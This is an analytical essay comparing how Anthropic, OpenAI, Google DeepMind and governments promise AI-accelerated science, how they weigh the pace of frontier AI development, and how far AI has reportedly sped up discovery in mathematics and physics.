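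The promise of faster science is also a reason to care about time. On 19 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei spoke about his father and a treatment that came too late for him (Singh, 2026, *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*). He said he believed AI could help scientists develop the next treatment sooner. His story shows how delay can harm a particular person, and few people would dispute that medical research should move faster.

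Amodei thinks it would be reckless for AI companies to go as fast as they can. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", but he thought slowing it slightly was possible. He argued that if democracies denied their rivals advanced chips, they would gain a lead of a few years and could use part of it to build AI more carefully. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that by June Anthropic was suggesting the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that developers elsewhere agreed and someone could enforce it. These conditions address the problem Amodei had raised in January, that nobody could make the others stop.

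In a CNBC interview on the day of the listing, Amodei compared AI that helps to build better AI to a car that can suddenly do 200 miles an hour when its driver is used to 60 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). He proposed driving at 90, which is still 50% faster than before, and using the rest of the gain to build the model properly.

This fits awkwardly with the video he released nine days earlier. If frontier development slows to less than half its possible speed and the four diseases still disappear within a decade, then either he had already allowed for the slower pace or the cures depend only weakly on the speed of frontier development. In the second case, pass-through is low, and patients would lose less from a slowdown than the promise suggests. It isn't clear from either statement which he has in mind.

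On the five points used for Hassabis, Anthropic's position in late 2026 was:

- Promise: an end to cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness, as part of a century of progress in biology.
- Date: less than a decade from November 2026, where the original forecast was five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.
- Conditions: developers and governments manage AI well, and nothing goes badly wrong on the way.
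- Beneficiaries: humanity as a whole, though Amodei says that wiping out infectious diseases everywhere also depends on dealing with poverty and inequality.
- Pace: slower than is technically possible, with no pause, and fast enough to stay ahead of authoritarian states.

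## OpenAI: science as a programme, a product and a goal

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its leaders usually put scientific discovery high among those benefits. Bret Taylor chairs the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. His list of benefits in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) begins with faster medical breakthroughs and accelerated scientific discovery.

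Altman has gone further in his essays. In *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) he listed "the discovery of all of physics" among the triumphs that AI would eventually make commonplace. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) he wrote that perhaps the most significant use of advanced AI was to speed up AI research itself, and he imagined doing a decade's research in a year, or a month. In *Abundant Intelligence* (September 2025), an essay about data centres, he suggested that with ten gigawatts of computing power AI might work out how to cure cancer, or how to tutor every student on Earth. He wrote that if computing power ran short, people would have to choose between the two, which nobody wants to do, "so let's go build".

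In that last essay, Altman uses a possible cancer cure as a reason to expand quickly, which Hassabis and Amodei mostly avoid doing. But he hedges the claim about a cure with "maybe", and he gives no reason to think that ten gigawatts would be enough to cure cancer or that much less would be too little.

### Seven months of OpenAI for Science

On 2 September 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, announced a group called OpenAI for Science. In a thread on X, Weil (2025) said it would build "the next great scientific instrument", a platform to speed up discovery. He planned to hire a small team of leading academics who already believed in AI and could explain science well, and pair them with a small team of OpenAI researchers. The two teams were meant to prove that AI models were ready to accelerate fundamental science.

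Weil gave four examples of what AI could already do. In one, GPT-5 Pro spent 17 minutes on a problem from a mathematics paper by his colleague Sébastien Bubeck and improved one of the paper's results by 50 per cent. In another, a custom model redesigned proteins related to stem cells for the company Retro Biosciences. Noam Brown, also of OpenAI, pointed out that this model was small and lacked the reasoning abilities of newer ones. The protein work is therefore better evidence for the usefulness of AI in biology than for the need to build frontier models.

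The group aimed to "compress 25 years of scientific progress into 5", according to OpenAI's *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs*, a notice for a public talk. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*, reported that Weil repeated the figures at a conference in February 2026, this time after an "if". Five times the normal pace is half what Amodei forecasts, but Weil was talking about all of science, and his five years had already begun, rather than starting once powerful AI arrives. It will be hard to say in 2031 whether OpenAI succeeded, because there is no agreed way to measure a year of scientific progress.

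The group's product was Prism, a free online workspace for writing scientific papers, which OpenAI released on 27 January 2026. The company developed it from Crixet, an editor it had bought. Researchers could ask GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's best model for science, to find related papers, check equations, revise the text or turn a photographed whiteboard into a typeset diagram. *Introducing Prism* (2026) predicted that AI would change science in 2026 as much as it had changed software in 2025. Prism was a modest start, since writing papers faster doesn't shorten the time needed to grow cells or complete trials.

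According to OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026), about 1.3 million people a week were already using the company's models for advanced science and mathematics. This figure does not measure how many discoveries resulted.

### Three days in April

Over three days in mid-April 2026, OpenAI lobbied for a larger role in the life sciences, launched a model for biologists and broke up its science group. On 15 April, Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) reported the company's argument that AI and automated laboratories could cut experiments from months to days. On 16 April, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind and called it the beginning of a "long-term commitment" to scientific discovery. On 17 April, Weil announced his departure, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026).

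OpenAI divided his group among its other research teams. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* reported that Prism and its staff moved to Codex, the company's coding product. A spokesperson said the change would put the science work inside the teams that build models, products and infrastructure. Quartz saw it as part of a wider effort to close side projects before a possible sale of shares. OpenAI had just shut down Sora, a video app that reportedly cost about $1 million a day to run, and was concentrating on coding and business customers.

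Both accounts could be true. Weil had wanted only a small team, and in a post at Prism's launch, which appears in Neowin's *OpenAI unveils Prism, a GPT-5.2 powered workspace for scientists*, he named better frontier models as the first thing faster science needed. If he was right, it makes sense for scientists to work alongside the people who train the models. But breaking up a group also removes the person accountable for its target, and moving a tool for writing papers into a coding product looks more like consolidating products than a plan for science.

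The best way to decide between them would be to see whether OpenAI assigned more or fewer people and chips to scientific problems after April. The company's announcements of the group, Prism and GPT-Rosalind give no headcount, budget or share of computing power, though Weil mentions a "small team".

### What OpenAI kept doing

GPT-Rosalind is a frontier model that OpenAI adapted for biology and drug discovery. It is named after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents the model as a tool for the early part of drug development, when scientists review evidence, form hypotheses and plan experiments. The first organisations to work with it included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute.

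OpenAI and the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics tested the model on unpublished RNA sequences and compared its results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of its ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at designing new ones. A later version only slightly outperformed GPT-5.5, OpenAI's general model at the time, on two of the company's own tests. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* gives the scores as 27.5 per cent against 25.1 in medicinal chemistry, and 21.6 against 20.4 in genomics. The gap was wider on help with laboratory procedures, at 63.2 against 55.8.

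In September OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to approved organisations worldwide, with published prices to take effect on 5 October. Paying customers give OpenAI a reason to keep improving the model even if the company's enthusiasm for science fades.

After the reorganisation, OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (July 2026) repeated the promise that frontier AI could help compress "decades of scientific progress into years". This time the company also made specific offers under the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme for AI in science: $4 million of access to Codex for about 2,000 researchers, and $3 million of model use for two large projects, one of which would look for better superconductors. Researchers could also buy up to $10 million of use for $2.5 million.

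The Codex offer comes to about $2,000 per researcher. The median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, at the prices customers pay. At that rate, an OpenAI researcher would use up a Genesis researcher's whole allowance in a little over three days. The comparison is rough because the Genesis researchers may have other sources of computing power.

In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results that its AI had produced. These are finished results that other people can check, so they are better evidence of OpenAI's commitment to science than a slogan, whether or not they show that discovery is getting faster.

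### A researcher for AI research

OpenAI has set its firmest dates for building an automated researcher. In October 2025 Altman said that the company wanted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). By March 2026 this goal had become the company's "North Star" (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). Pachocki, the chief scientist, pictured a whole research laboratory inside a data centre.

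OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached the first goal, by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The full researcher is due by March 2028. *Research acceleration* (2026) also reported that OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human researcher. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

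Unlike "25 years in 5", this goal has a deadline, a definition and a published measure of progress. But the work to be automated is AI research. OpenAI wants the system to advance deep learning and alignment, and the benefits it lists are cheaper intelligence, help with alignment and defences against dangerous AI. Better models might later find drugs, which is the route Amodei expects, but OpenAI has set no date for that.

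Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, rests the case for speed on defence rather than medicine. He wrote in a September essay that the strongest argument he saw for quickly training much smarter models was "the need to build defensive systems". Kahn (2026) called this argument circular in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, since it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Pachocki's essay also expressed hope that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until developers shared safety standards.

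OpenAI's own slowdown that summer gives a rare view of where its computing power goes. In August it restricted work on Astra, its newest model, for security reasons. Within a week the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2 per cent, and extra work on other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. The freed computing power could in principle have gone to scientific problems, but OpenAI's figures don't separate scientific work from the rest, so they don't show whether any of it did.

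### The Foundation's money

The OpenAI Foundation has made the largest financial commitments to health. It has pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, its name for preparing society for the risks of AI. In March 2026 Taylor said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in those two areas, as well as in jobs and community programmes.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* reports that the OpenAI Foundation gave away only about $41 million in 2025. Nearly all of it, $40.5 million, went to 208 community organisations, according to the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The Foundation made its first large grants for medical research in 2026.

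| Commitment | Amount | Announced | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation's long-term pledge | $25 billion | Before March 2026 | Curing diseases and AI resilience together |
| Foundation's plan for the next year | At least $1 billion | March 2026 | All its programmes |
| AI for Alzheimer's | More than $100 million | April 2026 | Six research institutions |
| Public Data for Health | More than $125 million | September 2026 | Open scientific datasets |
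| The company's support for Genesis | $7 million, plus discounts worth up to $7.5 million | July 2026 | Use of OpenAI's models |

The two health programmes add up to more than $225 million, which is over a fifth of the one-year plan but about 1 per cent of the $25 billion. The Foundation has announced these grants but may take years to pay them out. At $1 billion a year, the full pledge would take 25 years to fulfil. The Foundation was still hiring someone to run its Alzheimer's work when it advertised more than 20 jobs in 2026, and it described its team as small.

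Jacob Trefethen, who leads the health programme, is more cautious than the company's executives. In *AI for Alzheimer's*, he expects setbacks and gives no date for a treatment. He notes that researchers have tested more than 100 Alzheimer's drugs in trials since 2000 and that almost all failed. He calls the disease a clear test of whether AI can change what is possible in human health. The grants will help scientists map the causes of the disease, design drugs with AI and find better signs of the disease in the blood. The plan also includes trials that companies have little incentive to pay for, which will test cheap existing treatments such as lithium orotate and a shingles vaccine.

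Those trials could go ahead during any pause in frontier development. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Foundation's New Alzheimer's Effort* argued that money is what speeds up medical research, and that the Foundation was paying people to do it. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) partly agree in *Public Data for Health*. They say that AI has begun to contribute new knowledge in parts of mathematics, where checking a result requires no new data, but they expect many of the remaining breakthroughs against disease to need more observations as well as better models. So they are paying for a library of documents from failed drug programmes and for measurements of how the body absorbs drugs. ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026) reported that the University of North Carolina will receive $40 million to collect data for personalised cancer vaccines.

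These grants are good evidence that the Foundation takes health seriously, because it could have spent the money on something else and outsiders can follow what the researchers do with it. They are weaker evidence of the company's commitment. The Foundation controls OpenAI but makes its grants separately, and a grant to a university doesn't oblige the company to use any staff or chips for work on disease. The Foundation's ability to pay for research also depends heavily on OpenAI's commercial success, since its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. A slowdown that lowered the value of OpenAI's shares could therefore leave less money for medicine even if it didn't delay any useful models.

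OpenAI's public position in late 2026, set beside those of Hassabis and Anthropic, was:

- Promise: decades of scientific progress in years, with faster drug discovery and, through the Foundation, ways to prevent and treat Alzheimer's disease.
- Date: an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and no date for any cure. Weil's five years had no fixed end.
- Conditions: people keep control of AI, safety work keeps up, and the public makes informed democratic choices about how to proceed.
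- Beneficiaries: all of humanity, though the company's July statement also presents faster science as a source of American national power.
- Pace: continued work towards automated AI research, with slowdowns or stops when OpenAI judges the risk unacceptable.

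## Governments: scientific discovery as a national race

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The programme aims to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). AI companies usually present faster science as a benefit to humanity, but the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), begins by describing a race for "global technology dominance" and does not mention disease.

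### A platform for the national laboratories

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from particle physics to maintaining the country's nuclear weapons. The order directs the energy secretary, Chris Wright, to connect the labs' supercomputers, data and instruments in one system, the American Science and Security Platform.

The platform is meant to work as a loop. Researchers first train scientific foundation models, large AI models for a whole field such as materials science, on data the government has collected over decades. AI agents then use these models to look for promising designs and test hypotheses. Robotic laboratories carry out some of the experiments, and the results help improve the models. About 40,000 of the department's scientists, engineers and technical staff could contribute.

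Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, coordinates the other agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, according to the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery*. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. Research teams in the programme get access to partners' models and the laboratories' computers.

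Genesis mainly supports the use of AI in research. The order also calls for faster AI development, but the models it describes are specialised ones that researchers would train on federal data. If companies stopped training frontier models, the laboratories could still build these specialised models and keep using existing general ones, and would lose only what later frontier models might have added.

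### What doubling productivity would mean

The promise to double productivity comes from the department, not the order. Neither the order nor the department's launch announcement gives a unit of measurement or a starting level. The order does require an annual report to the president on the platform, its users and its results, including "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". Publications are the easiest of these to count, but AI makes papers easier to write, so their number could double without any increase in discoveries.

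The choice of inputs matters too, because productivity is output divided by input. Suppose the government cut research spending by 60 per cent and scientific output fell by 20 per cent. Output per dollar would double, although the country would produce less science. The department would have to report total output alongside productivity to make that decline visible.

The official target is much lower than the companies' forecasts. If productivity doubled steadily over ten years with spending unchanged, the decade would produce about 14 years' worth of research at the old pace. If it doubled on the first day, the decade would produce 20. Amodei forecasts roughly ten times the normal pace in biology, and OpenAI's science group aimed for five times. A doubling would be an extraordinary return on a government programme, but would not by itself make cures for most major diseases likely within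 a decade.

### The first year's money and results

The order committed no funding, as McKenzie (2025) noted in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*. Funding came later, through a $293 million call for research proposals. On 22 July 2026 the department selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) states that selection does not yet commit the department to pay.

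In October the Department of Energy added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each, and six smaller ones. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first year's total at 297 projects. One team will build a digital twin, a detailed computer simulation, of the SPARC fusion device. Another will look for better ways to manage underground reservoirs for geothermal energy. A team at the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that researchers can train models on it.

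The RNA project fits Hassabis's condition that a suitable problem needs enough data, and a larger database might do for RNA what the known protein structures did for AlphaFold. This is a sensible use of public money. The project addresses a shortage of data, which a more capable general model would not fix unless it could also run the experiments.

"Super Intelligence" in the title of the October announcement just means AI. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reported that Trump had told the United Nations in September that the technology was now officially called super intelligence. The department uses the name even for specialised RNA models. The term has a different meaning in the 2025 appeal to prohibit superintelligence.

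*US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) gives a much larger figure of $5 billion. Several agencies contribute to that total, which does not separate new money from research they would have funded anyway. The $293 million is easier to interpret. It equals about 3.5 per cent of the annual spending of the department's Office of Science, and some of it will cover projects that last several years.

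Over the same period the administration tried to cut ordinary research. Its 2026 budget request, published six months before the order, asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by about 57 per cent, the National Institutes of Health's by about 40 per cent and the Office of Science's by about 14 per cent. Congress rejected most of these cuts early in 2026. The White House had named the first two agencies as partners in Genesis.

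Some researchers now worry that Genesis is growing at the expense of other work. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Even if he is right about his own office, the worry is reasonable because the requested cuts would have removed much of what AI needs to be useful. For example, a laboratory gains little from a model that suggests new materials if it can't pay anyone to make them.

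By late 2026, the mission had a list of national challenges, a platform that it was opening to researchers and nearly 300 projects. The order had also asked for a first working version of the platform, for at least one challenge, by 21 August. The list, platform and projects are mostly inputs to science, so they can't yet serve as evidence that Genesis speeds up discovery. It would be unfair to expect many discoveries from teams that the department had selected only a few months earlier.

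### The Manhattan Project and the value of being first

In the order, Trump calls for an effort comparable in "urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. Wright and Kratsios both add a comparison to the Apollo programme. The Manhattan Project comparison has some basis in the department's history, since its laboratories grew out of that project. It is less convincing as a description of Genesis. The wartime scientists had one main goal, building an atomic bomb, and a great deal of money, whereas the order calls for at least 20 challenges in fields from semiconductors to fusion and makes much of the work depend on how much money Congress provides.

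The comparison better explains why the government is in a hurry. People remember the Manhattan Project as a race against an enemy who might get the bomb first. Under the order, faster science is likewise supposed to strengthen national security and further America's "technological dominance and global strategic leadership". The department's three priorities for Genesis are energy, discovery science and national security. Kratsios mentions medicine in his statement for the White House, but it is not one of the three.

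Treating discovery as a national race adds a sixth premise to the argument for speed, that whoever discovers first gains power over those who come second. The companies use this premise too. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, and OpenAI has presented faster science as a source of American strength. But their promises about cures would make sense without it, since American patients would benefit if a Chinese laboratory cured Alzheimer's disease. A new weapon or a way to break an enemy's codes, however, loses much of its value if the other side has it too.

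The two arguments therefore have different implications for slowing down. If the reason for speed is that patients are waiting, any delay that postpones a cure does harm, even one that every country accepts. The race argument is strong against a slowdown by the United States alone, but a slowdown that affected all countries equally would not change which country is ahead. Using the race argument against an international agreement therefore requires the further claim that rivals would cheat or that nobody could check compliance. That may well be true, but it is a question about verification that better science in the meantime does not settle.

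Racing can also hinder science. In a Science article described by McKenzie, Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler argued that researchers using AI must make their data, methods and code available for public scrutiny. The order, however, requires vetting users and protecting classified and proprietary information. Some of this is unavoidable at laboratories that look after nuclear weapons. But the more a government treats a discovery as a strategic asset, the less it will want to publish the details that other scientists need to build on it.

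### Britain, the European Union and China

Other governments have made similar plans, with less talk of dominance. The British government's *AI for Science Strategy* (November 2025) sets aside £137 million and focuses on research data, computing power and training for scientists. Its priorities include medical research, fusion, materials and quantum technology. Most of this plan for using AI in research could go ahead even if no one trained a larger general model.

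In *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (October 2025), the European Commission proposed RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, to pool computing power, data and researchers across the continent. RAISE began as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million. One part helps scientists in other fields use AI. The other funds research on AI itself, including work on safe frontier systems, and so gives modest support to frontier development.

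China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025. Science and technology come first among the areas where it wants people to adopt AI. To speed up fundamental discoveries, the council calls for large scientific models, shared datasets and the use of AI in major research facilities. Like the British strategy, this part of the policy is about using AI. Elsewhere the council asks for better general models, but it does not give scientific discovery as the only reason for building them.

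The three plans show that governments with very different political systems expect AI to be useful in research and are willing to pay for the data and equipment to support it. None of the plans shows that a country needs the world's most capable AI to improve its science.

### How the White House answered the calls to slow down

When Amodei proposed slowing the industry down on 12 September 2026, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed, Trump talked mostly about China and the economy. The White House had a science programme it could have cited, and Trump could have argued that a slowdown would hold back fusion power or new medicines.

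Trump told reporters the next day that AI would do more good than bad and that "Whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026). On 14 September he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Vice President JD Vance accepted that there were risks but said the companies' requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

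On 19 September Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the AI industry and announced an "AI Force" to watch for bad behaviour. He also predicted that AI might one day make up a quarter of the American economy (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*). Three days later he told the United Nations that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and that whoever mastered it first would win. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) also quotes him saying "we have to be careful".

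Trump's remarks quoted in these reports do not promise cures or discoveries, though he may have mentioned science in remarks that journalists did not quote. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, also does not include science among the reasons AI appeals to the president. He lists the race with China, the construction of data centres and power plants, the attention of technology executives, the stock market and a vision of American supremacy.

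Kratsios, who coordinates Genesis across the government, was best placed to make the scientific case. Instead, he said on Fox News on 20 September that a company which believed its technology was unsafe should simply stop, and didn't need anyone to force it. *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported his remarks and his view that talks with China about avoiding shared risks were essential.

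His challenge to the companies has some merit because they control their own training runs, but their main difficulty remains that a company that stops alone leaves the work to its competitors. Stopping together could create legal problems. On 18 September, a group of AI subscribers sued the leading developers, alleging that their agreement to coordinate a slowdown broke antitrust law. Altman had said that his company could begin without new legislation but would need the government's help with international coordination.

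Kratsios's position is also hard to reconcile with Trump's. If a slowdown would hand China the lead, and the lead is as important as Trump says, the government should be alarmed that American companies might stop voluntarily, rather than content to let them. The two positions could both make sense if neither man expected any company to stop.

The administration was unusual in opposing common rules. Shortly before Trump spoke at the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the White House and its allies were almost alone in wanting faster development without ground rules, and that even the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, differed from them. This weakens the claim that China would never consider slowing down, though a leader's public statements fall far short of a verifiable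 agreement.

### Four positions compared

By late 2026, the three companies had each attached a safety condition to their promises and accepted that development might have to slow, but the US government had done neither.

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI | US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Faster drug discovery and cures, clean energy, new materials | An end to cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness | Decades of scientific progress in years | Twice the productivity and impact of American science and engineering |
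| Date | AGI in two to three years; no current date for the end of disease | Less than a decade from November 2026 | Automated AI researcher by March 2028; no date for a cure | Within a decade of November 2025 |
| Conditions | Responsible development and coordination on safety | AI is managed well and nothing goes badly wrong | People keep control, safety work keeps up and the public has a say | Funding from Congress and security rules for the platform |
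| Beneficiaries | Everyone, especially people with diseases of the poor | Humanity as a whole | All of humanity, and American national strength | The United States, including its taxpayers, economy and security |
| Pace | More time than the race allows; a coordinated slowdown if risks demand it | Slower than is technically possible, without a pause | Continued progress, with slowdowns or stops if risks become unacceptable | No government slowdown; companies may stop if they wish |

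## Whether AI is speeding up discovery

When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow counted 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. He added that the company's AI had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it attempted (Fortnow 2026, in *Open No More*). None of these figures measures how many new ideas other mathematicians will use.

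The acceleration premise, that frontier AI greatly speeds up discovery, has the same ambiguity. People test it with at least four measures:

- Papers published.
- Tasks completed, such as a calculation, a program or an experiment.
- Important problems solved, meaning questions that a field cared about before anyone could answer them.
- Growth of useful knowledge, meaning what other researchers can understand and build on. This matters most to the premise and is the hardest to measure.

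A laboratory could finish twice as many tasks without answering any important question. A computer could also settle a famous question with a proof from which mathematicians learn very little.

### What AI proved in mathematics

The best evidence for acceleration is in mathematics, where AI has solved problems that experts had long before named as important. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Primes get rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any limit. Below one billion, the estimate is about 1,700 too high, out of nearly 51 million primes. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit. Bernhard Riemann's original statement was that the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood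 exceptions.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Volunteers checked it within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers confirmed that the hypothesis was stated correctly, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

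Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of another old conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, about how hard two similar formulas are to compute. For a square grid of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids both formulas have a huge number of terms, but the minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts that make it quick to compute. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists for the permanent.

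Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n-by-n grid takes at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, according to *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog that Fortnow co-writes. Any polynomial n^k equals 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n however large k is, so no polynomial number of steps is enough. The best known method takes about 2^n steps, which is still far more than this minimum. In Fortnow's view, P versus NP, the most famous question in the field, remains far out of reach.

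Few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved so soon. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. Only six months earlier, OpenAI had announced the first solution by a language model to a fairly well-known open problem.

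It is harder to say how much time AI saved. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been working on a proof without AI. He says his draft, which runs to more than 900 pages, is far from ready and has a number of problems (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). AI may have brought the answer forward by only a few years if Masullo's approach works, or by decades if it doesn't.

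### Why cheap checking helped

A mathematician can tell whether a proof works without running an experiment, and Lean makes this check fast even for an enormous proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) ran more than one program on Alpöge's proof. The fastest took just over three minutes on a powerful computer, and another took about 28 minutes. Readers who can check a proof this way don't have to trust the person or the AI that wrote it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that Lean certification goes well beyond what journals normally require.

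Fast checking also makes an AI very useful even if most of its ideas are wrong. Suppose that one idea in ten is right. Testing a hundred ideas at four minutes each takes less than seven hours and yields about ten correct ones. If each test takes six months in a laboratory, the same hundred ideas need 50 years of laboratory time. A laboratory can run many tests at once, but somebody has to pay for all of them, including the roughly 90 that fail.

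Fast tests also help developers train models, because a model can practise on problems that a computer marks automatically. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who argued after the Riemann proof that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Either way, the Riemann proof alone provides little evidence about subjects where tests are slow or people disagree about what counts as success.

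### Physics with and without a known answer

AI is now excellent at calculations in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) is a set of 50 research-level problems that physicists had solved but not published, so no model could have seen the answers in training. The AI agents got no hints from people but could search the literature and write programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Several of its answers looked wrong until the physicists found mistakes in their own solutions.

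A typical problem in the set would take a leading expert up to a day, so this saves a lot of time on a real part of a physicist's work. But the physicists behind the test also discuss why agents have not yet led any breakthroughs in their field. As with AlphaFold, people had already posed the problems, and here they had also made sure that each one had an answer.

The same model did much worse on problems that nobody had solved. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 open problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, with the background needed to work on them. GPT-6 Astra solved 14 per cent on average, or about 11 or 12 problems. Four AI models graded the answers without solutions to compare against, so the figure is less reliable than the *TheoPhysEval* score. The result is still impressive, since human researchers had solved none of these problems, but it is far below 98 per cent.

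Another benchmark, *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tests understanding by asking models to derive published results and then to work out what would follow if the theoretical conditions changed. The five models tested solved between 49 and 68 per cent of the derivations and, without access to outside material, between 19 and 74 per cent of the altered problems. Tools helped most of the models finish more problems, but they still made conceptual errors and left gaps in their arguments. A physicist who relies on such a model has to be able to spot these flaws, and most physical reasoning has no equivalent of Lean's three-minute check.

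### Solved but not yet understood

Mathematicians want proofs partly for what they can learn from them. Tao has said that they value the Riemann hypothesis because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's proof may well contain such ideas, but it is almost unreadable. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released no paper to explain it, and later said that the written version would be about 60,000 pages long, with most of those pages probably unnecessary.

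People began translating the Lean proof at once. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language, none of which it fully proves (Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). On 2 December Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a much shorter derivation but also left out the proof of a key estimate. These gaps don't affect the Lean proof, which is complete.

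The understanding may still come. Researchers often simplify important proofs years after the first version, and Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) describes several human proofs that Fortnow gave up on fully understanding. AI can also help simplify proofs. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length.

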